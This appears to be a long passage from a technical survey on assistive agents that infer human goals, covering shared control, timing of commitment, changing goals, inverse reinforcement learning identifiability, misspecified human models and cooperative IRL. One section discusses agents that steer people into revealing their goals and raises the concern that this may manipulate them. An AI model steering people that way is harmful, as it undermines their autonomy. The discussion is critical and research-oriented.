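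People nevertheless felt less in control with hindsight optimization, although they ranked it above predict-then-act in the feeding task. In an easier grasping task with 10 participants, hindsight optimization was again faster, but people tended to prefer predict-then-act (the difference could be due to chance). One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

Aronson and Short (2024) offer an explanation in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, treating the assistance as a machine the human operates and analyzing which movements the human can produce with it. When the goals are points in open space, the average-value rule moves the robot toward a point between them, weighted by the belief. The human can shift this invisible point but can't steer the robot directly, which Aronson and Short compare to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. The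 human also can't move the robot outside the region enclosed by the goals. The effect was probably weaker in the feeding study, where the joystick also moved the arm directly.

### When waiting for more evidence pays

In the cart task, an agent that is still unsure can act on the presses it has seen or wait for another. To compare these options, suppose the cart can stand still until the agent commits to one end, and cannot turn back afterwards. Each step of waiting reduces the reward for success by a fixed fraction.

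As before, waiting for a lead of two instead of committing to the first press raises the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.94. Two presses in a row match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and if they differ, the lead returns to zero. The agent therefore needs 1/0.68 pairs on average, or 2.94 presses. Waiting adds 0.141 to the probability of success and takes 1.94 extra presses, so it is worthwhile if the penalty per step is less than 0.141/1.94, or about 7% of the reward. The same calculation for a lead of three gives a much lower limit.

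| Commit at a lead of | Success | Average presses | Better than the row above if a step costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 1 | – |
| Two | 0.94 | 2.94 | 7.3% of the reward |
| Three | 0.98 | 4.85 | 2.3% of the reward |

If the cart moves one cell in the direction of each press while waiting for a lead of two, it finishes only 0.94 steps later on average. Waiting is then worthwhile at any penalty below 15%. Acting on weak evidence can therefore reduce the delay from collecting stronger evidence, provided the early actions are reversible.

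The average-value rule can wait when it should commit. After one press, it scores committing at 0.8. It scores waiting at 1 minus the penalty for a step, because it assumes the goal will be known by then. It therefore waits whenever the penalty is less than 20% of the reward, although waiting is worthwhile only below about 7%. At a penalty of 10%, it would wait for a lead of two and lose 0.194 in expected penalties to gain 0.141 in expected reward.

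Now suppose the agent can also ask the human which end is right. Asking takes an extra 2% off the reward, and the human always answers correctly, so it would raise success from 0.8 to 1. But the rule scores every action as if the agent will learn the goal on the next step anyway, so asking always scores 0.02 below waiting in silence. The rule never gives up reward for information because its scores don't reflect that some actions reveal more than others.

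Javdani and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in shared control, because the human is always steering. If the best actions differ between goals, the human's next input will usually show which goal is right. They add that deliberately gathering information would mean moving people to places where their choices differ most, and that earlier research found that systems that treat people as a source of answers frustrate them.

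The experiments by Fern and colleagues largely support this. In one game, 12 students walked through a grid of doors to fetch an object, while the agent tried to open the right door ahead of them. Two versions of the average-value rule cut the number of actions people needed by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an agent that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In simulation, searching three steps ahead, including how the belief might change, raised the saving from 54% to 62% but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In a cooking game with eight recipes, looking ahead made no significant difference. People in both games revealed their goals quickly by pursuing them, which left little more for a cleverer agent to learn.

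### When the human changes goals

Most of the methods so far assume that the human keeps one goal throughout the task. Aronson and Short examined what happens otherwise. Apart from rescaling, Bayes' rule adds each new piece of evidence to a running total for each goal:

log b_new(g) = log b_old(g) + log P(input | g)

The agent never removes old evidence from its running total, so the human has to cancel that evidence before the agent will follow a new goal. The effort this takes is proportional to the effort the human put into the old goal. In the cart task, the running total is the lead. On a much longer line, 50 presses towards the right end produce an average lead of 30. If the human then decides on the left end, each press lowers the lead by 0.6 on average, so it takes about another 50 presses before the agent assigns the two ends equal probability.

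Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old total by a number k between 0 and 1 at every step, so that old evidence fades. With k = 0.8, the cart's lead would settle around 3 instead of growing without limit, and after a change of goal the average lead would cross zero within four presses. But the fading also weakens good evidence when the human has not changed goals. At a lead of 3, the agent gives the cart a probability of 98%, and this seldom rises much higher. The paper does not test this method on people.

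Alternatively, the human model can include changes of goal. Suppose the agent assumes a 5% chance, before each press, that the human has switched ends. Even if the agent was certain that the goal was the right-hand end, its belief falls to 0.95 before the next press. One "left" then lowers the belief to 0.83 and a second lowers it to 0.49, however long the human had been pressing "right". Two mistaken presses in a row would lower it just as much, even if the goal had not changed.

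Tasks such as cooking add a further difficulty, because some of the work done for the old goal still counts towards the new one. Berries fetched for a smoothie, for example, are still useful if the human switches to a parfait. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built an agent that tries to detect when the human's goal changes. It keeps up to three subsets of the human's past actions that might still be relevant, and checks each against a bank of known ways to make each recipe. If no subset fits any recipe, it infers that the goal has changed. It then discards the actions that are useful for the fewest recipes until the remaining actions fit a recipe again.

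They tested the new agent in simulation on all 870 ordered pairs from 30 recipes and compared it with Recursive Bayesian, an earlier method that assumes a chance of switching at every step, much like the 5% above. When goals changed, the new agent settled on the right recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, even when the simulated human made mistakes on 10% of steps. When the goal stayed fixed, the two methods made their last wrong guess at about the same point. Detecting changes may not explain the whole advantage, because the new agent also chose actions to reveal the human's goal, while Recursive Bayesian only observed.

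### Steering the human towards revealing choices

An agent can infer a human's goal faster by creating situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls these situations critical decision points.

The agent has a bank of policies for each goal, covering the different ways a person might pursue it. Averaging the policies for goal i gives π̄ᵢ, the probability of each next human action under that goal. The disagreement in state s, after history H, is the sum over all pairs of goals:

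M(s, H) = Σ_{i<j} D( π̄ᵢ(a | s, H), π̄ⱼ(a | s, H) )

D is any symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold that the designer chooses. For the T-shaped track, let D be half the sum of the absolute differences. In the stem, the human presses "up" under both goals, so M is 0. At the junction, the human presses "right" with probability 0.8 and "left" with probability 0.2 under one goal, and these probabilities are swapped under the other, so M is 0.6. On the original line, M is 0.6 in every cell, so steering the human would gain nothing.

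To reach these points, the agent uses receding-horizon planning, which means looking a few steps ahead, taking one action and then planning again:

1. It builds a tree of possible futures, alternating its own actions with the responses it expects from the human.
2. It gives each future a cost, λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × information cost. The information cost should be low when the human's next action would reveal a lot.
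3. It takes the first action on the path to the cheapest future.
4. It observes the human's response, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and starts again.

(The general formula in the paper adds M itself to the cost, which would steer the agent away from informative states. The explanation around it makes clear that the opposite is intended.)

In the cooking task, the human and the agent take turns, and neither can repeat an action. The task cost favours general actions useful for many recipes, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water. As the agent uses these up, the human must take steps that fit fewer recipes. If the human's goal is either a salad or a stew, the agent might fetch the last shared ingredient, leaving the human to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

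The 30 recipes took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted any. In simulation, the table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

| Method | How the agent chooses actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | General actions, plus actions expected to reveal the goal | 0.70 |
| Information gain maximisation | The largest expected change in belief, plus a bonus for fitting the likeliest goal | 7.02 |
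| Critical decision points without history | As in the first row, but ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | Whatever fits the likeliest goal, after looking two steps ahead | 11.0 |

The differences are very large, but the conditions suited the new method. The simulated human never made a mistake or changed goals, and the network that estimated the belief had trained on action sequences from the same recipes. The researchers also had to adapt Bayesian Delegation, which was designed for partners who act at the same time. On a real robot, with one of the researchers as the human, the new method needed one extra step for one recipe and three for another, while the other methods needed seven to ten.

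It's also unclear how much the information cost contributes. When the researchers removed it and kept only the preference for general actions, the agent still predicted goals well but wasted more steps. When they kept only the information cost, the agent wasted fewer steps but predicted goals poorly, which is the reverse of what one would expect. So people seem to reveal their goals because the general actions get used up. Ghose and colleagues' agent for changing goals has no separate information cost.

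The second test was a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots, with a person steering the hider. The seeker had to work out which of several routes the hider was following, but could see the hider only some of the time. It learned to show itself, which made the hider swerve away, and then to drop out of sight and watch the hider resume its route at a critical decision point. In 30 real-world trials, again with a researcher steering the hider, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that tried to get closer whenever it saw the hider took 24 steps longer.

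This kind of steering may manipulate people, or at least give them extra work. Manipulation is a concrete concern because the method worked in hide-and-seek on someone trying to avoid being caught. In the cooking task, the agent tries to discover the human's goal without changing it, and the task cost discourages actions that would be unhelpful if its guess were wrong. The researchers set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10 by trial and error, to favour informative actions while still penalising unhelpful ones. Readers can infer little from this ratio about how much inconvenience the researchers would accept, since the two costs use different scales.

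The second worry is harder to assess. The cooking simulation counts every step equally, whoever takes it. If the agent did all the fetching and left the human with the fiddly steps that distinguish one recipe from another, the score would not show it. But an agent that wastes seven or more steps on the wrong recipe also burdens the human. Only researchers played the human in the real-robot tests, so there is no evidence yet on whether other people would notice or mind the steering.

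Asking openly would avoid some of these problems, and in the cart task one question is well worth 2% of the reward. The 2026 paper suggests combining language with critical decision points, so that a person could name a dish and the agent could infer the details from their actions. But people can't always tell the agent what they want. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a bricklayer wearing hearing protection on a noisy building site, who switches to indoor work when it rains and has no way to tell the robot.

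## Recovering a reward function, and how far behaviour determines it

A reward function can represent both a person's goal and what they would give up to reach it. Two taxi drivers heading for the same airport may take different roads because one dislikes left turns and the other dislikes motorways. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover such trade-offs from behaviour, so that an agent could plan a route that suits each driver.

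A reward function may also carry over to new situations better than a record of what the human did. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even a slight change in the effects of actions can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function stays the same. For example, a driver's usual route is no help once a road on it closes, but knowing that the driver dislikes left turns still helps in choosing a detour.

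### From optimal behaviour to maximum entropy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the human always acts optimally and described the set of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. If the human always drives the cart right, the set contains every reward function for which moving right is at least as good as moving left in each cell. This includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function that separated the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives.

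This works badly when the human makes mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues explain in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that there may be no reward function that makes imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed describing each path by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and finding a policy whose average feature counts match the human's. But many policies can match those counts, and their method had no rule for choosing between them.

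Ziebart and colleagues chose the probabilities that match the human's average counts and are otherwise as spread out as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. When every move has a certain outcome, the probability of a path is

P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

f(path) is the list of feature counts, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The path's total reward, θ · f(path), is the sum of each count times its weight. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(path)) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. This is a noisily rational human model applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

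The best weights are the ones that make the human's actual paths most probable. The algorithm starts with a guess and repeats five steps:

1. It works backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state.
2. It converts these totals into action probabilities. An action's probability is its share of the total for that state.
3. It works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate how often the model expects to visit each state, and so how much of each feature it expects per trip.
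4. It subtracts these expected counts from the human's average counts. The difference is the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the human's paths more probable.
5. It raises the weights of features that the human encountered more than expected, lowers the others, and returns to the first step until the counts match.

Suppose two equally long routes lead to cell 7, one of them through a puddle, and the human crosses the puddle in two trips out of ten. With a weight of 0 on the puddle, the model predicts 0.5 crossings per trip, but the human averages 0.2, so the algorithm lowers the weight until the two match, at −1.39. If other trips gave a weight of −0.5 for each extra cell of distance, the agent could infer that the human would rather walk two extra cells than cross the puddle, but not three.

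Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had covered more than 100,000 miles. The model had 22 features for types of road, speeds, lanes and turns. Each trip had its own destination, but the researchers assumed the same feature weights for every trip and driver. They gave the model the start and end of 7,403 new trips. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time.

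A model that applied noisy rationality separately at each junction scored 77.3%. The path model's improvement over it was small but statistically significant. Junction-by-junction models can also assign different probabilities to equally good routes. If one of three equally good routes branches off at the first junction and the other two separate later, such a model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while the path model gives each route a third.

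The same approach can infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. It learns reward weights from past trips, uses them to predict how someone would drive to each destination, and applies Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each destination is given the route so far. IRL can therefore supply the human model for an agent that keeps a belief over goals. But accurate predictions of where people drive do not prove that the weights describe what they want.

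### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the human drives the cart directly and always goes right. The human may want to reach the right end, with a reward of 1 for entering cell 7, or to get away from the left end, with a penalty of 1 for every step on the track and 100 for finishing in cell 1. Both reward functions make "right" the best press in every cell, so an observer couldn't tell which one the human has, no matter how much driving they watched on this track.

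Suppose someone adds a third exit directly above cell 4. A human who wants to reach the right end will ignore it, but one who wants to get away from the left end will take it, because it is one step away instead of three. An agent that had settled on the wrong explanation would take the cart to the wrong place, even though it had correctly predicted every press on the old track.

A noisily rational human reveals a little more, because the frequency of a worse action shows how much worse it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown. Suppose the agent knows π(a | s), the probability of each human action in each state, perfectly. The reward functions that fit are then exactly those of the form

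R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

where λ measures how random the human is and v assigns any number at all to each state. Whichever v the agent picks, it turns out to be the value function for the resulting reward. Behaviour therefore leaves one free number per state. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1).

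For example, suppose a human presses "right" 80% of the time in every cell, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is log 0.8, or −0.22, for every "right" and −1.61 for every "left". A human with this reward likes pressing "right" and doesn't care where the cart goes. Now let v be 10 in cell 6 and shrink by 10% with each cell to the left, with zero at both ends of the track. The reward becomes 9.8 for entering cell 7, 5.0 for entering cell 1, and between −0.3 and 0.3 for every other move. A human with this reward cares almost entirely about where the cart goes, but would still press "right" 80% of the time in every cell.

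### What extra data can settle

Watching the same human in a second setting can help determine the reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that two settings can be enough to determine it, except for an added constant that never affects behaviour, if the reward is the same in both but the effects of actions, or the discount factors, differ sufficiently. Roughly, any other change to the reward function that leaves behaviour unchanged in one setting must alter it in the other. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the same question for two or three experts in different environments, and for experts who differ only in how they discount the future.

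Different discount factors help identify the reward function because an impatient person's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards, while a patient person's also reflect later ones. It would be hard to find two people who want the same things and differ only in patience, so changing the environment seems more realistic.

An agent that can choose the environments in which it observes a human may need only a few. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish harmless ambiguity, such as whether all the rewards should be twice as large, from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. They give an algorithm for a learner that can observe behaviour in any environment it chooses. The number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of experiments.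 The human could also help by choosing actions that distinguish between possible reward functions, since an agent can learn only a limited amount from a single action taken literally.

But an agent helping someone in a kitchen can't keep rebuilding the kitchen. If it learns a reward function in one environment and acts in another, there is no general guarantee that the reward function will be accurate there. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that two reward functions can fit the same behaviour in the first environment and still be at distance 1 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the environments differ in only one state. In the cart example, no press made before the third exit was built could show what the human would think of that exit.

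This is a worst case, and an IRL algorithm won't necessarily pick the worst reward function that fits the observed behaviour. The agent also may not need the whole reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that data from sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good behaviour in a new one, even when the data don't fully determine the reward function.

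### When people are less reliable than the agent assumes

All these results depend on the human model being correct. Suppose 60% of presses point towards the goal, but the cart agent's model uses 80%. When one goal leads by two presses, the agent gives it a probability of 0.94. But each press should multiply the odds by only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 instead of 4, so the correct odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

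| Lead | What the agent believes | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Seven | 0.9999 | 0.94 |

An agent that commits at a lead of two therefore expects to fail in about one episode in 17 but fails in nearly one in three. To be right 94% of the time, it would have to wait for a lead of seven, which takes an average of 31 presses instead of about four.

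The agent still favours the same end as an agent with the right model would, because both treat a press as more likely to be right than wrong. But it counts each press as if it were 3.4 presses. This does no harm if the agent has to choose an end immediately, but it does a lot of harm if the agent uses its belief to decide when to stop waiting or whether a risky move is safe. After three "right" presses and no "left" ones, the agent puts the risk that the goal is at the other end at about 1.5%, when it is really 23%.

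Assuming the wrong noise level for the human's actions has a similar effect in IRL. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it multiplies the inferred reward function by a constant. If the human is half as consistent as the agent assumes, every inferred reward is half as large as it should be, but the best policy for the human stays the same.

### Which errors IRL can tolerate

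In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out which other errors an agent can tolerate when it has unlimited data. If it assumes that the human is always optimal, it can tolerate none. The noisily rational model, by contrast, still leads to the optimal policies as long as the best action in each state is also the one the human chooses most often. A human who presses correctly 60% of the time in cell 4 and 95% of the time in cell 6 would not mislead the agent. But if the human got confused in cell 6 and usually pressed the wrong button there, the agent would conclude that going back was the right move.

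If the best policy is unavailable, the agent needs to know which of the others the human would prefer, so it needs a correct ranking of all policies. An agent that infers the reward using the noisily rational model will still rank them correctly if the model's noise level is wrong, but any other error in the model can make the ranking wrong.

The agent also has to know how far ahead the human looks, which is represented by the discount factor. In 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that any error in the discount factor can lead to the wrong policy, but they expected a small error to be mostly harmless. In 2024, they proved that no error, however small, is guaranteed to be mostly harmless.

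To see why, let Φ assign any number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel out along a path, so they don't affect behaviour and IRL can't detect them. But suppose the agent assumes γ = 0.91 when the human's discount factor is 0.90. Under the human's discounting, the additions no longer cancel and instead leave a bonus of 0.01 × Φ(s′) for every visit to s′. If Φ is 1,000 in some cell, the bonus is 10, which is ten times the reward for reaching the goal.

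An ordinary algorithm would probably never add such enormous numbers without a reason, so the theorem is a poor guide to the usual size of errors. A list of goals rules out such numbers completely. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate note that if only one move can earn a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters. The cart's list has this form, since each goal rewards only the move that enters it. The list therefore provides information that behaviour can't, which is useful if the list is right but harmful if it leaves out the true goal.

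There is less evidence on typical errors than on worst cases. Skalse and Abate describe 2021 experiments in which Chan and others tried many models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is more encouraging than the theorems, and suggests that an imperfect human model is often worth improving. Errors about which options the human had may be more dangerous. For example, an agent might infer that a human preferred the left button when the other button was stuck. Freedman and others studied this kind of error and found that the results could be catastrophic.

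Real people also depart from the standard models in ways that more data won't fix. Many studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about imminent rewards. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that such behaviour can fit two reward functions whose best policies differ under ordinary discounting. An agent designed to help someone act more patiently might then be unable to determine what to do. Most human models also assume fixed habits, but people learn as they act. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer what people want while they are still learning how to get it.

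Fitting a reward function may not reveal that the model of human behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that even then the algorithm has a well-defined reward function to find, but it may not be the human's own.

### Whether behaviour can separate preferences from mistakes

An agent might try to avoid these errors by learning the human model and the reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never be enough for this. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

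Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the agent is free to choose the planner. If someone drives the cart right every time, perhaps the person wants cell 7 and is good at getting there, or wants cell 1 and is systematically bad at getting there. Without further assumptions, whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst loss possible.

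The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and three absurd explanations contain almost nothing else:

- The human wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
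- The human wants to perform exactly the actions observed, and never looks beyond the next one.
- The human wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always picks the worst one available.

They argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious those mistakes were. This part of the argument is a conjecture, based on how complicated human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple theory of them. The result also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest.

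A simpler part of the argument doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in the sensible explanation, so that the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it is given, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short. Watching the person in more environments solved the earlier problem, but it doesn't help here because the two explanations agree in every environment.

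In the cart task, a human who wants cell 7 and presses towards it 80% of the time looks exactly like one who wants cell 1 and presses away from it 80% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave room for a solution. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". In the cart task, it is enough to assume that people press towards what they want more often than away from it. It is harder to find the right assumption for someone who keeps meaning to exercise and never does. That person might be weak-willed, or might not really want to exercise.

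Another reply is that designers are not limited to watching. They can tell someone which goal to pursue, see what the person does, and learn the human model from that. A report of success or failure also helps, which is why an agent trained by reinforcement learning can cope with a human who has mixed up the buttons. So the argument is a strong objection to learning everything from behaviour, but a much weaker one to systems that get some information in another way. (An agent that helps without inferring a goal avoids the problem altogether.)

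### Learning what the human believes

An agent can make sense of some human mistakes if it knows what the human believes. Someone who wants to move the cart right to cell 7 has good reason to press "left" if they think that button moves it right. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine built an agent that tries to learn such beliefs by assuming that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it.

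The agent first watches people perform tasks whose rewards it knows. It looks for a set of imagined rules that would make their actions sensible, using the noisily rational model to judge how well each set fits. It needs several tasks with different goals, because if people aimed only for cell 7, it could explain anything they did by supposing that they thought every button led there. Another version of the method assumes that people expect only outcomes that some real action could produce.

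Once the agent has learned the rules the human imagines, it can help even if the human's final destination is unknown. For each input, it works out what the human expected to happen, then takes the real action whose result comes closest. If the human presses "left" expecting the cart to go right, the agent moves it right.

In simulation, standard IRL failed to learn the right rewards from people with mistaken beliefs, while IRL that used the learned beliefs succeeded. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

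Twelve people then played the landing game. Their unassisted play would have made more sense in a slower game, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. With the agent's help, they had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

It's less clear that the players had mistaken beliefs. The agent's help cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft would also help someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the learned beliefs were accurate, but they had no way to check them directly. Behaviour leaves both beliefs and rewards uncertain, a problem that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines in general. In tasks with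 continuous movement, the method's model of people's beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers, and the researchers say that larger models would need better ways to rule out false explanations.

### Estimating reliability, and noticing when nothing fits

The agent can also estimate how reliable the human is. In the cart task, it can do this without knowing any of the goals, by checking how often two presses in a row agree. As before, they agree with probability 0.68 if presses are 80% reliable, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if presses are 60% reliable. A hundred separate pairs would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases. Using the estimated reliability would correct the overconfidence in the table above.

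But a reliability of 20% also gives 0.68, so agreement between presses can't show whether the human presses towards the goal or away from it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation again. A few episodes with a known goal would distinguish the two cases.

If an agent is unsure how reliable the human is, it can also become less confident when no goal on its list explains the behaviour. Suppose the human wants to keep the cart in cell 6, which is not on the list, and the cart obeys every press. The human presses "right" twice to get there, then alternates "left" and "right" to stay close, making 11 "rights" and 9 "lefts" after 20 presses. An agent that is certain the human is 80% reliable still gives cell 7 a probability of 0.94, because "right" leads by two.

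Suppose the agent starts out considering it equally likely that presses are 80% reliable or random. After the first two presses, it gives cell 7 a probability of 0.75. After all 20, that probability falls to 0.51, because random pressing explains the presses about 22 times better than 80% reliable pressing toward cell 7 does. The agent has detected that something is wrong and can hand back control or ask.

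This protection is limited because the agent can't distinguish a careful human with an unlisted goal from a careless one with a listed goal. It becomes less certain of the goal without learning what the human wants. This uncertainty also takes time to develop. The first two presses fit cell 7 perfectly, and an agent that committed to that goal then would have taken the cart past cell 6 before the human had done anything to suggest a different one.

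## Treating the human as a partner who acts to inform

Someone who knows that an agent is watching and trying to help has a reason to act differently from someone working alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person making coffee. The person would teach an onlooker more by showing where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long than by making a cup efficiently, but IRL does not account for this kind of teaching.

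Their alternative is the assistance game, in which the human and the agent both try to maximise the human's reward. An agent that learns that someone wants coffee will therefore try to get that person coffee, instead of wanting coffee for itself.

### The assistance game and its reduction to a POMDP

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set S of world states, which both parties can see
- a set of actions for the human and another for the agent
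- a transition function T(s, h, a, s′), the probability that human action h and agent action a lead from state s to state s′
- a set Θ of possible goals (or reward parameters), of which only the human knows the true one, θ
- a reward function R(s, h, a; θ), which both parties share
- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, which both parties know
- a discount factor γ

A solution is a pair of policies, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. Neither party gets extra reward for teaching or learning, but the human teaches because a better-informed agent will earn more reward later. The hidden-goal Markov decision process does not allow for such teaching.

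Problems with two decision-makers who see different things are usually much harder than POMDPs, because each may have to consider everything the other might have observed. In an assistance game, the human's only private information is the goal, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single imaginary coordinator who, like the agent, doesn't know the goal. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the agent and a rule that gives the human an action for every possible goal. The human applies the rule to the true goal, and the coordinator learns about the goal from the resulting action.

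In the cart task, the rule could be "press right if the goal is cell 7 and left if it is cell 1". If the human never hit the wrong button, the first press would reveal the goal. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or 7 × 2 = 14 for the cart. The reduction also proves that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief.

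The weak point is the reliance on a coordinator. Pressing away from the goal would work just as well if the agent expected it, so the human and the agent have to agree on a rule before the human learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a real person to follow such a rule. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) also notes that a game may have several stable combinations of signals and interpretations, so a human and an agent who had never met could each settle on a different one.

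### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating like an expert is not always the human's best choice, even when the agent expects an expert. In the game they use as a counterexample, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it.

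An expert who ignored the agent would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If θ were 0.49, for example, staples would be worth slightly more.

| Human makes | Value | Agent then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The expert's choice is worth 0.02 more at first, but it leads the agent to infer that the human strongly prefers staples, which lowers the later reward by 4.1. In general, making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each gives 51, so the mixed choice is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it stays better until θ reaches about 0.55.

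Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a simulated grid. The human drove for the first half of each episode, and the agent started the second half alone from a random cell. The reward in each cell was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point, and the agent inferred the weights by maximum entropy IRL. One simulated human simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the path with the highest value of

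reward along the path − η × (distance from target features)²

The target feature counts were the averages an IRL agent would expect from someone with the true weights, and η set the balance between earning reward and teaching. In an example with two rewarding areas, the teaching human visited both, while the expert went to the better one and stayed there, so the agent learned little about the other from the expert.

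Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the agent inferred the reward more accurately from the teaching human and lost less reward when it acted alone. This was true with both 3 and 10 features. The simulated teaching human had exact knowledge of how the agent would learn, which real people lack.

It also helped if the agent expected the human to make some mistakes. Many reward functions have the same best path, so if the agent expects perfection, the human cannot show which one is right.

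### Planning for a human who plans for the agent

The coordinator's problem quickly becomes very large because the coordinator has to consider every possible rule for the human. With three human actions and six goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules at every step, and each can be paired with any of the agent's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid this search.

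The human knows the goal, so the planner can calculate what the human would do instead of trying every rule. It works backwards from the end of the task. A plan σ consists of an action a for the agent now and a follow-up plan v(h) for each action h the human might take. The planner has already worked out the value of every follow-up plan, so it can calculate how good each action is for the human:

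Q(s, h, σ) = Σₛ′ T(s, h, a, s′) V_v(h)(s′)

Here s includes the goal. The value of the whole plan is then

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ maxₕ Q(s, h, σ)

This version of Bellman's equation includes the human's choice of action, which depends on what the agent plans to do next. An ordinary POMDP would instead give each human action a fixed probability. The planner now has to compare only the agent's own actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds an optimal solution. In a cooking task with three recipes, the time needed to find a solution fell from 394.5 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

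The new update also allows for human mistakes. The designer can replace the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by their probabilities under a noisily rational model or any other model based on Q. The simulated human then sometimes chooses badly but still takes the agent's response into account.

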